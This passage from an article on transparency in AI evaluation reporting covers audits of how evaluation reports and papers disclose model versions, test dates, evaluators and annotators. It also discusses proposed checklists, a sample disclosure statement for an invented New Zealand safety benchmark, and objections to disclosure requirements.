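None of these forms has a "yes" in the law column, so a team could complete them all without telling readers that its labels assume a drinking age of 21.

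### Twenty evaluation reports

Staufer and colleagues also scored 20 reports on leading models, published by developers and outside evaluators between 2023 and early 2025. For each of nine components, a report got 2 points for full information, 1 for minimal and 0 for none. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report that stated there had been no outside review and explained why would get full marks for that component.

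The average score was 0.86 out of 2. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25). They scored lowest on the integrity of the process, which includes conflicts of interest (0.15), and on the evaluators' access and resources (0.35). Twelve reports mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background.

Reporting quality varied among documents from the same company. Four Google DeepMind documents scored between 0.56 and 1.44, the highest score of any document. An auditor who read only one would have formed a misleading impression of the developer's reporting.

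### A checklist for outdated models

The last form in the table comes from an audit of a different omission. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used a language model to code 18,574 papers that evaluate AI models, mostly on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models the researchers tested. Psychologists have a similar habit of testing undergraduates in Ohio and drawing conclusions about people in general.

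The median paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one available on an index that merges many benchmarks. That gap is about 1.3 times the one between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But only 18.4% of the papers with accessible full text stated when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to assume a date for most of them. Under other assumptions, the median gap ranged from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among 746 papers that did state a date, it was 3.5 points. The missing dates make the size of the gap hard to establish, and missing countries would cause the same difficulty in an audit of national assumptions.

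VERSIO-AI is a proposed reporting checklist of 13 items, such as the exact model version, the date of the tests and the tools available to the model. Three items are classed as essential and would add an estimated 500 characters to a typical paper. The checklist is still a draft, and the article proposing it and the separate specification differ on which omissions should lead a journal to reject a paper outright.

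Gringras and Salahshoor don't estimate what disclosure would achieve. They plan to repeat the audit in 2028, but note that this would show only whether papers had changed. Linking a change to the checklist would need a separate study.

### Few people fill in the forms

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) say in *EVALUATION CARDS* that most of these forms have remained proposals. They argue that checklists duplicate work teams have already done for model cards and system cards, so their own system fills in as much as it can from public repositories, papers and results databases.

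Across 635 benchmarks, the median benchmark had public information for only 10.7% of the fields. Some of the gaps may exist because the software missed information that a person would have found. Developers reported especially little about their own tests. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported results, developers filled in 0.0% of the basic fields needed to repeat a test, compared with 16.6% for outside parties.

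Disclosure can also decline. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index (cited by Gringras and Salahshoor).

### Publishing an answer that authors already give

Yong and colleagues propose that ACL publish the languages authors already enter in its submission system, OpenReview. Anyone could then count the languages each year without reading hundreds of articles, and authors would not have to fill in another form.

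A separate field also makes an unstated default easier to notice. An author can easily write a whole paper about "harmful prompts" without mentioning English, but someone filling in a box marked "languages" has to enter something or leave an obvious blank. The structured tables in the registry of paediatric trials suggest that such fields can help.

The proposed field covers only language, and someone who downloads the paper might never see it. It also wouldn't apply to system cards and company blog posts, which don't pass through a conference. ACL could add fields for the annotators' country and the law the labels are based on, though this would require some work from authors.

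### A specimen statement

A short paragraph in the paper could answer all ten questions in the codebook. This one describes an invented benchmark:

> KauriSafe has 800 prompts in everyday New Zealand English, which we wrote to test chatbots for use in New Zealand. We adapted the harm categories from AILuminate, and the labels follow New Zealand law as of March 2026. Twelve annotators in Auckland and Dunedin labelled the replies; seven described themselves as Pākehā, three as Māori and two as Samoan. Our repository gives the judge model's version and prompt. Labels on alcohol, gambling and medicines may not suit other countries.

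(Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent.) The paragraph is 78 words, or just under 500 characters, about the space that the three essential items of VERSIO-AI would take. The date matters because a change in the law could make a label that was right in March wrong by December. The phrase "described themselves" shows that the categories are the annotators' own, not the team's guesses.

### Objections to disclosure

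Some researchers will object to the extra work. Staufer and colleagues concede that fuller reporting takes time that evaluators often lack, particularly in small organisations. At *PLOS ONE*, manuscripts whose authors received the checklist spent a median of nine days in the editorial office instead of six. Writing 78 words takes a few minutes, but finding out where the annotators lived may be impossible once a project is over. Conferences should therefore announce the question well before the deadline and accept "we didn't record this" as an answer, so that auditors at least don't have to guess what an omission means.

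Disclosure could also expose annotators. Dunedin is a small city, and colleagues there might work out who the two Samoan annotators were. The team could avoid this by leaving out the cities or by reporting five "Māori or Pacific" annotators, following Staufer and colleagues' advice to combine such details. The danger is greater for a test about blasphemy or separatism, where annotators could be harassed or prosecuted for their labels. The team could then give only the country and explain why it withheld the rest.

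The *PLOS ONE* experiment supports a further complaint, that authors will tick the boxes and change nothing. Reviewers would have to check the answers, which is practical only if the checklist is short. They can easily confirm a benchmark's language from its files. A conference could check the annotators' country by asking a random sample of authors for the recruitment settings from their crowdwork platform. A specific claim is also easier to challenge than an omission. If authors report that their annotators lived in Dunedin, a former annotator from Manila can point out the mistake.

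The hardest objection to answer is that disclosure doesn't change the benchmark. Disclosing AILuminate's US norms, for example, does not remove them. Disclosure helps only people who act on it. A buyer in Jakarta could give the score less weight, and a researcher there could relabel the questions about alcohol. Other teams could also use the statement to decide which population to recruit to repeat the work, as with psychologists' statements of constraints on generality.

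Even these readers have to see the statement, but a leaderboard usually shows only the benchmark's name and a score. Putting "New Zealand" in KauriSafe's title could fix this, though its developers might worry about losing citations. If a company then used KauriSafe to approve a chatbot for Australia, someone would still have to check the labels against Australian law.
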